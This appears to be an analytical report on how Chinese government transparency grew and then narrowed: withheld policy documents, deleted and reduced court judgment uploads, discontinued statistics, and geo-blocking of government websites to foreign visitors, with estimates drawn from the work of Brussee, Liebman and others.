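# The decline of transparency into Chinese government and industry, and whether it can be recovered

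## What outsiders could learn about China, and how

From the late 2000s to the mid-2010s, China's government published more and more of its laws, plans, budgets, statistics and court judgments. Foreign governments, companies, journalists and scholars came to rely on this material, supplemented by databases, conversations in China and satellite images. Much of that access has since narrowed. Whether anyone can restore it depends a good deal on how the information became available.

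Transparency is the degree to which outsiders can learn what a government or company is doing, whether it tells them or they find out themselves. A government that publishes nothing about its missile bases is still fairly transparent about them if it builds them in open desert.

### Four routes out

Outsiders get information about China in four ways. The state publishes it, commercial and academic databases resell it, people in the country gather it, and observers abroad detect it remotely.

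China's state publications are unusually important because the leadership governs through documents. *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* (Brussee, 2024) describes them as the tools that turn ruling ideology into daily politics, so outsiders can read them to learn what officials are supposed to do next. The best-known example is Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in 2015. Foreign governments learned from the published plan itself which advanced industries Beijing meant to build up, and it worried them.

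PKULaw, Peking University's database of laws and policies, resells official texts by collecting them in one place and charging a subscription for full access. Brussee found nearly 15,000 central-level documents there from 2008, compared with 2,610 from 1990. Scholars use such collections as a convenient way to study trends, but document counts can mislead. If the number of documents on elderly care rises after 2000, the government may have made more policy or only released more of it. Brussee cites a published article on elderly care that treats the rise as growth in policymaking. These databases also cannot include texts that no agency has released.

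Large collections also make data aggregation possible, which means combining many harmless public records to reveal something sensitive. Brussee did this when he used the serial numbers on State Council documents to estimate how many the cabinet withholds. If the public can find numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10, then number 6 exists but has been withheld. There may also be documents after the last known number. He treated this as a case of the "German tank problem", the problem of estimating the length of a numbered series from a sample. The usual formula multiplies the highest number seen by one plus one over the count of items seen, then subtracts one. Here that gives 10 × (1 + 1/9) − 1, or about 10.1, so the series probably stops at ten and the disclosure rate is about 90 per cent. In 2022 a State Council-level document warned of aggregation risks for the first time.

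Interviews can reveal what official websites leave out, such as politicians' motives. *Understanding Experimentation and Implementation* (Kim and O'Brien 2021) draws on 13 interviews that Kim held between February and June 2018, eleven face to face in Beijing with professors, policy experts and officials, and two by telephone with local officials in Shandong and Hunan. An official in a Beijing district that had piloted open government recalled that many colleagues first thought the reform hasty and unsafe. A professor suggested that Zhou Qiang, a former governor of Hunan, had championed openness to stand out from his rivals for promotion. The sample is small, and the remark about Zhou is one academic's guess at his motives. To hear such accounts, researchers have to be in China and free to ask questions.

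Satellite images let outsiders observe China without anyone's cooperation. In the summer of 2021 American researchers found fields of missile silos under construction in the country's north-west. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies identified an estimated 119 silos near Yumen, and that on 26 July the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington, announced another 110 near Hami. Such counts involve a good deal of inference. According to the FAS's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, dome shelters stood over at least 14 silos at Hami and workers had cleared soil for 19 more; analysts projected the rest from the site's grid-like outline. The domes also hid most of what lay beneath them. The FAS's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo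 Construction* describes a commercial radar satellite image of a dome at Yumen, taken that July, in which analysts could make out the frame of an external airlock, some activity in the middle where the silo hole should be, and not much else.

Work like this is open-source research, which draws conclusions from publicly available material. People who do it for security purposes call it open-source intelligence. Governments also have national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own tools, such as satellites, for observing another state without its help. Private analysts and governments both do monitoring, which is the collection of information about another party's activity. Verification is using that information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. Researchers monitored the construction of the silo fields quite well, but China had signed no treaty that limited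 its silos, so there was nothing to verify. Even if a treaty had capped the number of loaded silos, pictures of domes would not have been enough to tell whether China was obeying it.

The same gap matters for artificial intelligence. The United States and China may each be willing to limit what they build if the other does too. But a state that cannot see its rival's chips, laboratories and military projects cannot tell whether the rival is keeping its promises. It must either trust the rival or assume the worst, and if it assumes the worst, it has little reason to hold back itself. AI is also harder to monitor by satellite than a silo field. A satellite can photograph a large data centre's roof and power supply, but the images don't show what the machines inside are computing. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on documents, databases and people, but Brussee found that "science and technology"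 is among the topics on which Chinese agencies are more likely to withhold information.

### Why a one-party state published so much

The legal basis for most of the publishing is the Regulations on Open Government Information. A State Council meeting passed them on 17 January 2007, Premier Wen Jiabao promulgated them on 5 April, and they took effect on 1 May 2008, according to the Chinese decree, the State Council's *中华人民共和国政府信息公开条例* (2007). English-language sources differ on the date of adoption. The translation hosted by CECC, a US government commission, *Regulations on Open Government Information of the People's Republic of China* (2007), gives it as 5 April. Premier Li Keqiang signed a revision on 3 April 2019, and it took effect on 15 May that year, according to the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on the Disclosure of Government* (2019).

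The 2007 text required agencies to publish many kinds of information without waiting for a request, normally within 20 business days, including regulations, development plans, statistics, budgets, procurement catalogues, and the results of pollution and food-safety inspections. County governments also had to publish the terms on which they took land and compensated the people living on it. Citizens and organisations could request anything else, and the agency had 15 business days to answer, with one possible extension of the same length. The text does not mention foreigners, but they benefited unintentionally, since anyone who read Chinese could open a budget once an agency had put it on a public website.

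The policy was meant to let Chinese readers monitor officials, mostly local ones. Kim and O'Brien trace it to February 1988, when Zhao Ziyang, then the Party's leader, took a boat trip in Guangdong, questioned the vice governor about his expensive cigarettes and kept talking about corruption. A month later he was promoting a "system for handling affairs openly". Beijing learns about the localities largely from local officials, who have every reason to make themselves look good. The reasoning was that villagers who know what compensation the rules promise them will notice when someone skims it and complain to a higher level.

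Local officials understood this. The leaders of Dongcheng, a pilot district in Beijing, reported this complaint in 1989: "the upper head catches a cold, and the lower head takes the medicine". Zhao lost power that year after the protest movement, and the project was mostly idle until Zhu Rongji became premier in 1998 and revived it, starting with the townships. Guangzhou passed the first local regulation in 2002, and Shanghai's 2004 version became the main model for the national regulation. Kim and O'Brien read this history as a contest in which the centre wanted openness more than the localities did, and the resistance they document throughout makes that convincing.

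The central government kept pushing for more disclosure after 2008. From 2012 the State Council issued yearly lists of priorities for disclosure, such as budgets, affordable housing and food safety. A programme to encourage online government required participating counties to publish data in 385 categories, and from 2014 every annual report on disclosure had to include a 58-item table. Beijing also wanted openness to count in performance reviews. The Wilson Center's *China Promotes Open Government as it Seeks to Reinvent Its Governance Mode* describes central instructions on this but leaves unclear whether they meant reviews of departments or of individuals. Officials Kim interviewed in 2018 regarded openness as a criterion for their own promotion.

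In Brookings' *China’s Governance Puzzle* (2017), the transcript of a book launch, the political scientist Jonathan Stromseth presented data on 31 provinces over two decades in which greater transparency went with less corruption. His team's case studies also supported the link. Early disclosure rules helped Guangzhou, while an aggressive state-led campaign in Chongqing failed. The correlation may not mean that transparency reduced corruption, since a well-run province may both publish more and have less corruption. Stromseth thought the benefits depended on an active press and some protection for civil society. China's leaders believed transparency would help. Within weeks of taking power in late 2012, Xi Jinping called transparent government the key to fighting corruption.

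Citizens and firms also needed to see the rules in order to comply with them. Horsley (2007), in *China Adopts First Nationwide Open Government Information Regulations*, adds that several emergencies had taught the leadership the dangers of withholding information: the SARS epidemic in 2003, a chemical spill in the Songhua River in 2005, and violent protests over land seizures. She also mentions China's international commitments to greater transparency, but judges the domestic motives stronger.

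Open government also served investors, since a company deciding whether to build a factory in a Chinese city wants to know the permit rules, fees and development plan before it commits money. Caixin Global's editorial *To Improve China’s Business Environment, Access to Government Information Must Be Widened* (2019), published at the time of the 2019 revision, made the commercial case in its title. Horsley's *Open government developments in China* likewise lists economic development among the Party's reasons for continuing with open government even as it tightened political controls under Xi.

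These reasons are all practical, and none is based on the public having a right to information regardless of the consequences. A government that publishes information because doing so is useful can stop if it comes to think that publishing does more harm than good.

### How open it was at its best

Public access to official information grew quickly for a while. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, reports that the average delay before State Council policy documents appeared online fell from more than two years to 91 days in Xi's first full year in power. In the years right after he took over, the National Bureau of Statistics increased the number of indicators it published by 673 per cent. MERICS finds that access to top-level State Council documents peaked in 2015, when the public could read 88 per cent of them.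 Brussee, who separates the documents by type, finds the same 88 per cent peak for the most authoritative series but dates it to 2018. The disagreement matters for explaining the later decline, but on either count roughly one top-level document in eight was not public in the best year.

The Regulations also bind only administrative agencies, leaving out the organs of the Communist Party, which hold much of the power in China. MERICS notes that this omission covers the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Horsley, writing two weeks after the Regulations appeared, thought their general effect was to favour secrecy. Many local rules had declared disclosure the principle and secrecy the exception. The national text dropped that, forbade any release that might endanger "social stability", and left in place a state secrets law broad enough to cover economic and social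 development. Officials could face criminal charges for releasing the wrong information. In theory they could also be punished for releasing too little, but the risk of criminal charges probably weighed more.

The 2019 revision widened access in some ways and narrowed it in others. In China Law Translate's translation, *Open Government Information Regulations of the P.R.C. (2019)* (2019), Article 5 makes disclosure "the norm", and requests are no longer tied to the applicant's "special needs", a phrase in the 2007 text that Horsley had feared would become a test. But Article 16 now lets agencies withhold internal matters, drafts, records of deliberation and law-enforcement case files, which is much of what an outsider would want to see to understand how a decision was made. RTI Rating's *The People’s Republic of China Ordinance on Openness of Government Information* (2020), part of an international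 scoring of access laws, marks the Regulations down because no independent body hears appeals and secrecy provisions in other laws override them.

Practice varied as much as the law did. Shanghai, the model city for disclosure, met about 80 per cent of valid requests in full or in part in 2006, yet Horsley believed that no plaintiff had won any of the 73 disclosure lawsuits filed there up to then. Elsewhere, in the early 2000s, some grassroots officials withheld the information the public most wanted, and Kim and O'Brien cite reports that others made up data. Disclosure by the courts was also uneven. MERICS estimates that they put about 52 per cent of their cases online in 2017, with higher courts and the richer eastern regions publishing more. Cases that involved politically well-connected parties were frequently missing, so foreign scholars who counted corruption verdicts in those years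 could count only the ones that judges had been willing to publish.

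## Government records and statistics that were withdrawn

The Chinese state now publishes a smaller share of its records than it did in the late 2010s, and it has taken down some that it had already published. Nobody issues a list of what is missing, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who used official numbering to work out what was missing, or who had saved copies before the originals disappeared.

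### Policy documents

Brussee made the most careful count of missing policy documents. Between 2021 and 2023, he used custom programs to collect about 310,000 documents from more than 80 websites of national and provincial Party and state bodies. Most were policies, and the rest were related material such as leaders' speeches and meeting records. He used the documents' serial numbers to estimate what share of each series the public could read.

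Disclosure fell most steeply for the State Council's most authoritative series of documents, known as *guofa*. The council published 88 per cent of them in 2018, the peak year, but only 54.5 per cent in 2022. The share published from the matching General Office series fell from 88 per cent in 2020 to 75 per cent in 2022.

These percentages are based on few documents. The PKULaw database holds only 71 General Office documents of all kinds for 2021, so the General Office's 13-point fall probably amounts to a dozen documents or fewer. Still, faulty collection is unlikely to explain the gaps, because Brussee checked his own collection against PKULaw and found 68 General Office documents for that year, close to PKULaw's 71. Slow publication is also a poor explanation, since the usual delay is now only 10 to 20 days. A document from 2022 that was still missing in late 2023 was probably withheld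 deliberately.

The trend was less regular in the provinces. In 2022, disclosure of top-level documents in Henan, Shanghai, Hubei and Guangdong fell to its lowest level in at least eight years, but Brussee considers these declines minor compared with the gains since 2008. Some other provinces began to publish more only in recent years.

Chinese officials often cite other policies by title, including policies that were never published. Brussee used these citations to study which subjects agencies withhold. He extracted the cited titles, checked which documents he could find in full, and tested which words were typical of published or unpublished titles. A positive score means a word is more typical of published titles. "Transport" scored 13.93, "agriculture" 7.60 and "pensions" 6.05. At the other end were "data" at −6.24, "cadre" (the Chinese term for an official) at −5.94, and "science and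 technology" at −5.67. The method can detect a withheld document only if a published one mentions it, so it probably misses the most secret material.

Government disclosure has risen over time for the environment, education and social policy, but since 2014 it has fallen for science and technology, state-owned resources, personnel management and international affairs. The best-known example is the 14th Five-Year Plan on Science, Technology and Innovation, which Beijing has not released. The plan covers many of the technologies that China and the United States compete over. Outsiders know it exists because local governments, such as Jiangsu's in 2021, refer to it in their own plans.

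The State Council has also withdrawn some of its instructions about openness. In 2023 it issued no list of disclosure priorities, for the first time since the yearly lists began. That year it also removed from its working rules two phrases that had appeared in almost every high-level document on the subject since 2014, one calling transparency a basic principle of government work and the other calling disclosure the norm.

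Documents also disappear after publication. Brussee drew 50 random links from each of his source websites, more than 4,000 in all and every one from 2021, and tried them again in October 2023. Only 80.2 per cent still worked. That nearly 20 per cent of policy documents become unavailable within two years is the finding people are likely to remember from his study, and it needs breaking down:

- About 10 per cent of the links failed because the website would not load. Some of these failures may come from geo-blocking, which means refusing a web request because of the country it comes from, and the documents may well still exist.
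- Another 7.7 per cent broke when an agency rebuilt its website. The agency may have moved the documents elsewhere, but this doesn't always happen. When the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development rebuilt its site in late 2021 or early 2022, it left behind a large archive of local policies, including some of the earliest local plans for the social credit system, China's programme for rating the trustworthiness of firms and people.
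- Officials had deliberately deleted about 1.9 per cent. Some of these documents were merely out of date. Others had become embarrassing, such as local orders to blacklist people who missed a Covid test, which officials hurried to take down after an outcry online.

Deliberate deletion therefore removed roughly one in fifty policy documents over two years. It is a much smaller problem than non-publication, at least for this kind of record.

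### Court judgments

Court judgments were a far larger collection, and their deletion mattered more. Until the 2010s, hardly anyone but the parties to a case could obtain a Chinese judgment. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, launched a website called China Judgments Online, and from 2014 it required courts nationwide to post most of their final decisions there. No law required this, because the open government rules do not cover courts. According to Liebman, Stern and colleagues, in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, the court's leaders wanted to curb misconduct by lower judges, make rulings more consistent and raise the standing of a weak institution.

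By August 2020 courts had posted more than 100 million cases. Lawyers used them to argue from earlier rulings, and scholars in China and abroad used them for some of the first large quantitative studies of Chinese law. The collection was never complete. The rules exempted state secrets, divorces, mediated civil cases and any others "not suitable for publication". A court that withheld a case was supposed to post the case number and the reason, but Liebman and colleagues found only one provincial high court, Jilin's, that did so consistently.

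The first big removal that outsiders noticed came in early 2021. The online magazine ChinaFile cited a media report that court officials had taken at least 11 million cases off the site over three months as part of a "migration". It later added a correction because its contributors could not establish how many of the cases had been restored.

Liebman and colleagues' data allow a partial check of the 11 million figure. On 20 August 2020, the site held 67.4 million cases decided between 2013 and 2018. On 20 July 2021, it held 66.9 million from the same years, about 530,000 fewer. If 11 million cases went offline, either the court had restored most of them by July 2021 or most dated from 2019 or later. The 11 million figure is therefore poor evidence of permanent loss.

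The total changed little over those eleven months, but the number of available criminal cases from 2013 to 2018 fell by 633,153, or about 9 per cent. Administrative cases, in which people mostly sue the government, fell by about 5 per cent. Civil cases rose slightly, probably because courts were still posting old ones that had been waiting on appeals.

Liebman and colleagues could identify which criminal cases had disappeared from the site because they had a copy of all 42 million cases that courts had made public between January 2014 and early September 2018. For cases decided in 2015 and 2016, they compared their copy with the live site by type of crime and selected the crimes for which at least a third of the cases were missing. They then read up to fifty randomly chosen cases for each of these crimes and searched the site for them by hand.

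| Crime | Cases from 2015–16 in the researchers' copy | Still online in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels and causing trouble | 45,872 | 2 |
| Illegal business activities | 8,713 | 5 |
| Extortion | 7,904 | 1 |
| Using sects or cults to undermine the law | 1,347 | 0 |
| Counterfeiting registered trademarks | 2,174 | 1,191 |
| Organised crime | 125 | 37 |

"Picking quarrels" is a vague offence that covers both street fights and online criticism of leaders. ChinaFile reports that one of the cases that disappeared was that of Luo Daiqing, a University of Minnesota student. A Wuhan court had sentenced him to six months for Twitter posts comparing Chinese leaders to cartoon characters. The court itself had posted the verdict, and foreign newspapers had linked to it.

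Most of the deleted cases were very different from Luo's. The illegal business cases that the researchers read mainly concerned people who had sold cigarettes, farm products or lottery tickets without permission. Liebman and colleagues call this pattern "sensitivity contagion", in which a few awkward cases lead officials to remove every case involving the same crime. Chinese lawyers had long criticised the illegal business offence as so ill-defined that almost any conduct could fit it, and this may have been enough to make officials remove more than 8,000 routine judgments.

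Some deletions were more haphazard. Trademark cases involving Nike and Michael Kors disappeared while others involving Apple and Volkswagen stayed up, and courts within Guangdong province differed in how many cases they removed. Individual courts probably made these choices. When the team checked again in 2022, Guangdong had removed all 84 of its cases on the abduction and trafficking of women or children, but Henan, which had the most such cases in the researchers' copy, had even more on the live site.

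ChinaFile's contributors saw a clearer pattern, a purge of judgments that embarrassed the Party or made Chinese society look bad. They found that almost all judgments containing words such as "Twitter", "feminism" and "national leaders" had gone. Both accounts may be partly right, but Liebman and colleagues had better evidence, because they could compare the site with a full earlier copy, while ChinaFile's contributors mostly had to rely on their earlier searches. Neither group could find out who had ordered the deletions.

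Dui Hua, an American human rights group, found that over 640 judgments and rulings on crimes against state security, a whole chapter of the criminal law, had disappeared from the site by mid-July 2021. A search for "inciting subversion of state power" returned nothing. But Liebman and colleagues looked at four other crimes missing from the site's menu of offences and found most of the cases still online. For some crimes, officials seem to have made the judgments harder to find without removing them.

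The team also looked for signs that the court had restored deleted cases. Between July 2021 and July 2022, the number of available criminal cases from 2013 to 2018 rose by 2.6 per cent, but the number of trial judgments kept falling slightly. The increase came from appeals and from rulings on whether to shorten prisoners' sentences. Courts seem to have posted many of these for the first time just as the deletions were drawing attention. Liebman and colleagues wonder whether the Supreme People's Court ordered this to offset the deletions, but they have no proof.

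The fall in new uploads kept more court judgments from the public than deletion did. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, the Supreme People's Court has acknowledged that it published 19.2 million judgments in 2020, 14.9 million in 2021 and 10.4 million in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Steady Retreat From Transparency* gives a steeper fall, from roughly 23 million in 2020 to 9 million in 2022. The court's own figures are safer to use, and even they amount to a drop of almost half.

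Counting cases by the year in which courts decided them shows a steeper decline. In October 2023 Liebman and colleagues found 14.4 million civil cases on the site from 2019 and 4.9 million from 2022. The number of posted criminal cases fell from 1.48 million to 177,350 between those years, and the number of posted administrative cases, which are lawsuits against officials, fell from 556,353 to 854. Courts often post judgments a few months late, so some cases from 2022 may have appeared since, but a delay of that length could not explain the drop in administrative cases.

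The Supreme People's Court then began building a separate collection for its own staff. According to Radio Free Asia's *China to limit access to court judgment searches to internal use*, the court's General Office ordered local courts to upload every judgment since January 2021 to a new database by the end of December. Lawyers would not be able to search it. (The Council on Foreign Relations dates the leaked order to November 2022, but this is probably a mistake, since the court announced the database in late 2023.) The court also announced a public database of a much smaller set of edited cases meant to guide judges.

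The court defended the changes by saying that the old website was hard to use, exposed private information and created security risks when outsiders copied judgments in bulk. The privacy concern has some substance. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that people had struggled to find new jobs after judgments in their labour disputes appeared online. Courts had also often failed to remove names as the rules required, especially in the early years. But courts can protect workers by deleting their names, and privacy does not explain the removal of nearly every judgment for a particular crime.

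The internal database has not so far replaced the public site, although many observers expected it to. Wu and Yang report in *Missing Cases in China's Courts* that China Judgments Online is still running, that uploads have partly recovered since 2024, and that the site held more than 166 million judgments in July 2026. It held 141 million in June 2023, so the net gain is roughly 8 million a year, well under half of what the court published in 2020. Nobody yet knows whether the recovery extends to every region and type of case.

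Wu and Yang built a portal that estimates, for each court, how much of the caseload from 2013 to 2022 ever became public. Chinese courts number their cases in sequence within each division, so a court's criminal trials have one series and its civil trials another. Wu and Yang applied the German tank method, which Brussee used on State Council documents, to the case numbers in more than 140 million judgments from 3,638 courts. They tested the estimates against 110 known totals from courts' annual reports and from internal statistics in Henan. The median error was 4.1 per cent for criminal cases and 9.5 per cent for civil and administrative ones.

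Between 2013 and 2018, courts published roughly 68 per cent of their criminal cases, 57 per cent of administrative cases and 40 per cent of civil cases. Courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published much less. Availability rose until 2020 and declined substantially from 2021. These estimates are generous because the portal counts a case as available if the team's database contains any record of it, even if the record is partial or the court has since deleted the judgment.

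### Statistics

*China investors vexed as economic data slips into information black hole* (Jennings, 2023) reported that Chinese statistics bureaus at different levels of government had also discontinued hundreds of data series in recent years. This count is hard to interpret, because statisticians everywhere retire series when a survey changes or an industry shrinks. The count also gives a series on an obsolete product the same weight as one that investors watch every month. Two series that ended in 2023 are more revealing, because both measured something that was going badly.

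In March 2023 the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing its measure of consumer confidence, which had been weak, as Fortune (2023) reported. The unemployment rate among people aged 16 to 24 in China's cities then rose from 20.8 per cent in May to 21.3 per cent in June, the highest on record. On 15 August the bureau announced that it would no longer release unemployment rates by age group, including the rate for people aged 25 to 59. It said that it needed to "further improve and optimise labour force survey statistics", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). On the same day it published disappointing figures for the rest of the economy.

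In January 2024 the bureau resumed publishing the youth unemployment rate, under a new definition that excluded students. The rate for December 2023 was 14.9 per cent. The bureau said the new method gave a more accurate picture of unemployment (Lim, 2024).

The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who either have work or are looking for it. The old definition counts students who want a part-time job in both numbers, and the new one counts them in neither. If 100 young people are in the labour force and 21 are unemployed, the rate is 21 per cent. If 20 of the 100 are students, 9 of them unemployed, excluding students leaves 12 unemployed people out of 80 and lowers the rate to 15 per cent, even though nobody has found a job.

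These numbers are invented, but they show how a change of definition alone could produce a fall as large as the one between June and December. Some of the real fall may have come from young people finding work. To separate the two effects, an outsider would need a rate for the same month under both definitions. There is a reasonable case for the new measure, since a student who wants a few hours of tutoring work is in a different position from a graduate with no income. The bureau could have made that case while publishing both series. Instead, it stopped the old series at its peak and began the new one half a year later with a lower number, which gave people good reason to suspect its motives.

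The record on statistics is more mixed than the record on court judgments. The analyst Christopher Beddor told Lim that China's data reporting had improved over the 15 years he had followed it, though unevenly: "sometimes one step forward and one step sideways". Professional forecasters disagree on how far to trust the headline figures. According to Fortune (2025), estimates of 2024 growth from Goldman Sachs and Citigroup matched the official 5 per cent, while the Rhodium Group, a research firm specialising in China, put it at 2.8 per cent. Outsiders have to test the headline figure against more detailed series, and the test becomes less reliable each time the bureaus drop one.

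### When missing records look like missing events

In Brussee's example of the article on elderly care, the number of published documents rose, but perhaps only because a larger share of documents was being published. When records are withdrawn, researchers can make the opposite mistake and read a fall in published records as a fall in the activity those records cover.

The drop was starkest for administrative lawsuits, in which citizens sue the government. The number on China Judgments Online fell by more than 99 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Wu and Yang's national figures show total caseloads rising while uploads fell, and caseloads have kept rising since. The Supreme People's Court's draft work report of March 2026 gives 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases for 2025, up 10.8 per cent on the year before. That total covers cases of all kinds, so it cannot show that lawsuits against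 officials held steady, but it makes a fall of more than 99 per cent in such lawsuits very hard to believe.

Researchers often try to correct for changes in publication by using shares instead of raw counts. This works only if the missing records are a random sample of the whole, and in China they are not. For example, the offence of picking quarrels appears in 23,044 of about 816,000 criminal trial cases from 2015 in Liebman and colleagues' copy, or 2.8 per cent. On the live site in the summer of 2021, it appeared in none of about 763,000. The total had shrunk by only 7 per cent, so a newcomer could not have told from the size of the collection that these cases were missing.

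Late additions can also distort the record. The researchers' copy contained 27,454 rulings from 2014 on shortening prisoners' sentences, but by July 2022 the live site had 43,820. A scholar who compared 2014 with a year for which courts had added fewer old rulings could easily mistake the extra postings for evidence of a more lenient policy.

The danger is greater for technology policy, because there is no equivalent of the national court caseload to check against. Disclosure of science and technology documents has fallen since 2014, so counting published policies will probably underestimate Beijing's effort in that field. Brussee advises comparing only the types of document that agencies publish routinely, such as opinions, regulations and plans. This should work reasonably well for pensions or transport. It would not have helped with the 14th Five-Year Plan on Science, Technology and Innovation,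 because plans are among the types that agencies usually publish.

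## How access from abroad was blocked

Unlike deleted court judgments, many Chinese records are still online and open to anyone in China, but they do not load for a reader in Berlin or Washington. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) uses the term Reverse Great Firewall for the ways Chinese government bodies keep foreigners from reading information hosted in China. The original Great Firewall stops internet users in China from opening at least 311,000 foreign domains.

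Brussee warns against drawing the parallel too closely, although the name suggests a single system. He found no public Chinese law or policy document that mentions geo-blocking, and the methods vary by locality. Outsiders also find it hard to tell when they are being blocked, because they see only an error message or a page that never finishes loading, and a broken website can look the same.

### Where a request can fail

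The administrators of a Chinese government site can block access from abroad through the domain name system (DNS), which browsers use to look up the numerical address of the machine that hosts a site. They can set the site's DNS entry so that only lookup servers in China get an answer. A browser abroad then reports that it cannot find the site. Brussee checked dozens of these failures by hand, and all were due to geo-blocking. Real DNS faults do happen, but they are easy to spot and repair, so a failure that lasts for a long time and affects only users abroad is unlikely to be an accident.

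If the lookup works, the request may go next to a content delivery network, a commercial network of servers that relays a website's pages to readers from a machine near them and filters out attacks. Because it already sorts readers by location, it can easily treat those abroad differently. In Brussee's test, all the websites of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, returned a "bad gateway" error, which normally means that one server got no usable answer from another. The sites opened without trouble in mainland China and Hong Kong, but the network was sending foreign readers to machines in France or the Netherlands that failed to deliver the page.

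That could have been a misconfiguration, so Brussee forced his requests from abroad to go straight to the network's machines in China. The requests arrived and immediately returned the same error, this time with a trace of what appears to be a firewall product from Wangsu, a Chinese security company. A misconfigured server in France cannot explain that result. The Shaoyang case shows how easily a deliberate block can be mistaken for a technical fault.

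A request that gets past the delivery network can still fail on its way through China. Brussee traced one from the Netherlands to the website of a provincial department in Shaanxi. It crossed Germany, entered China at Huizhou in the south, went up to Beijing, came back to Huizhou, and then passed through Taiyuan to Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi. He allowed up to 30 stages and 30 seconds for each, but the request never reached the website. He attributes this to a bottleneck in the network, which is probably right, though a single trace isn't enough to confirm it. The last point the request reached was Shaanxi's own economic information centre, and a firewall silently discarding foreign traffic there would produce the same result.

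Finally, the request reaches the server that hosts the site. The server can work out the request's country from the numerical address it came from, and refuse it with the standard error "403 Forbidden". This is the easiest block to recognise, because the error shows that the server received the request and refused it, while the same request from Shanghai brings up the page.

### What Brussee measured

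In November 2025 Brussee tested all 13,508 websites listed in China's official register of government sites. More than 8,000 belonged to prefecture-level governments (the tier between province and county) and their departments, and only 63 to national and ministerial bodies. He sent his requests through home internet connections in 14 countries or regions, because websites often reject traffic from large data centres as spam. Shanghai was one of the 14 and served as the baseline. He tried each site three times from each place, using a different home connection each time and allowing 15 seconds for a response.

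Of the sites tested, 91.3 per cent loaded from Shanghai, 66.4 per cent from Hong Kong and 64.9 per cent from Taiwan. Fewer than half loaded from the other locations tested, ranging from 49.7 per cent in South Africa to 46.7 per cent in the Netherlands. The true gap between Shanghai and the rest is a little wider, because Brussee's tools used a DNS lookup server outside China even for the Shanghai test, so DNS blocks affected that test too.

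| Where the request fails | Share of government sites | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 2–3% | Almost certainly |
| Content delivery network | Under 1% | Yes in Shaoyang, hard to tell elsewhere |
| Routing inside China (time-outs) | 38–40% | Mostly not, as far as anyone can tell |
| Refusal by the server | 5–7% | Yes |

Brussee's estimate that roughly 10 per cent of the sites explicitly block foreigners is partly an extrapolation. From the United States he directly observed 1,125 blocked sites, or 8.3 per cent. Other requests timed out before reaching the server, so nobody can know whether those sites would have refused them. Brussee applied the overall refusal rate of 5.6 per cent to these sites, which brought the total to 1,420, or 10.5 per cent. This total is slightly too low, because the 5.6 per cent is a share of all sites, including those his requests never reached. Among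 the sites they did reach, the refusal rate was nearer 10 per cent, which gives a total of about 1,600 blocked sites, or 12 per cent.

About half of the Chinese government websites in the study fail to load from abroad, but most of those failures are time-outs, which look like the product of weak infrastructure rather than deliberate blocking. Time-outs are rarest around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where the country's main international internet gateways are. Local government websites time out more often than national ones. Most prefectures have few time-outs or none, while in others nearly every site fails. Officials trying to hide information from foreigners would more likely start with the ministries, or with Xinjiang and Tibet, but time-outs are not widespread in either region.

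The results from Hong Kong and Taiwan fit this explanation less well. Two-thirds of the sites loaded from Hong Kong and others openly refused access, so time-outs cannot have exceeded 30 per cent of requests. Fewer than half the sites loaded from Tokyo, which is not much further away. Hong Kong and Taiwan may have better connections to the mainland. But about a third of the sites that openly block the rest of the world make an exception for these two places, and if some time-outs were silent blocks with the same exception, they would produce similar figures. Brussee's explanation is still more likely for most of the time-outs, though some may well be deliberate.

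Weak infrastructure can also have political causes. MERICS says Beijing sends all cross-border traffic through a few chokepoints to control international connections, and slow foreign access is a side effect. The inspectors who grade government websites require pages to load within 15 seconds but do not have to test from abroad, so local officials gain nothing by fixing the problem. In July 2024 the authorities announced six new international gateways, in Guangxi, Shandong, Yunnan and Hainan. These would not help with servers that refuse connections from abroad outright, but if time-outs fall once the gateways open, the case for the infrastructure explanation will be much stronger.

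### What the study cannot show

Brussee tested the sites in a single month, and no earlier study had tested the same ones, so his results cannot show whether access is getting worse. Copies of known geo-blocking sites in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, suggest that the practice began only in the early 2020s. There is no such evidence for the much larger number of sites that time out, and many of them may never have loaded well abroad.

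Brussee and Kai von Carnap ran an earlier test for MERICS, published in 2024, in which they tried to open 517 government sites from abroad. On average 74 per cent loaded, servers refused 3 per cent of the requests, and bottlenecks and other technical problems stopped 13 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent of sites were also down inside China. The drop from about three-quarters of sites available in that test to under half in the 2026 figures looks like a rapid closing of the Chinese internet.

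But MERICS explains in its notes on method that the 517 were the most visited government sites, while the larger study also covers thousands of minor local offices, whose websites time out more often even without blocking. The earlier test also counted only 403 refusals as geo-blocking and left out DNS blocks. The share of sites returning refusals rose from 3 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent, but those figures still compare different sets of websites. Explicit blocking has probably spread, but the best evidence comes from the histories of individual sites.

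The study also gives every website the same weight, so a county office counts for as much as the Supreme People's Court, although lawyers and scholars abroad would miss the court's site far more. The share of sites that foreigners cannot open is therefore a poor guide to how much useful information they have lost. The test also cannot show why any administrator chose to block access. Brussee calls his evidence on motives circumstantial. He relies on the fact that large-scale blocking followed a State Council warning about data aggregation in 2022, which is only a correlation.

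### Who blocks, and who has stopped

Anhui, an inland province of more than 60 million people, was the first to consistently block visitors from abroad. Archived copies of its website show occasional blocks before October 2022 and a continuous one since. At least 51 of the provincial government's subdomains now block foreign IP addresses, as do most of the departments and localities under it. In Henan the number is 41 and in Hainan 16. Tibet's regional government mostly uses DNS blocks instead, as do at least 41 prefecture-level cities across the country on at least one site each.

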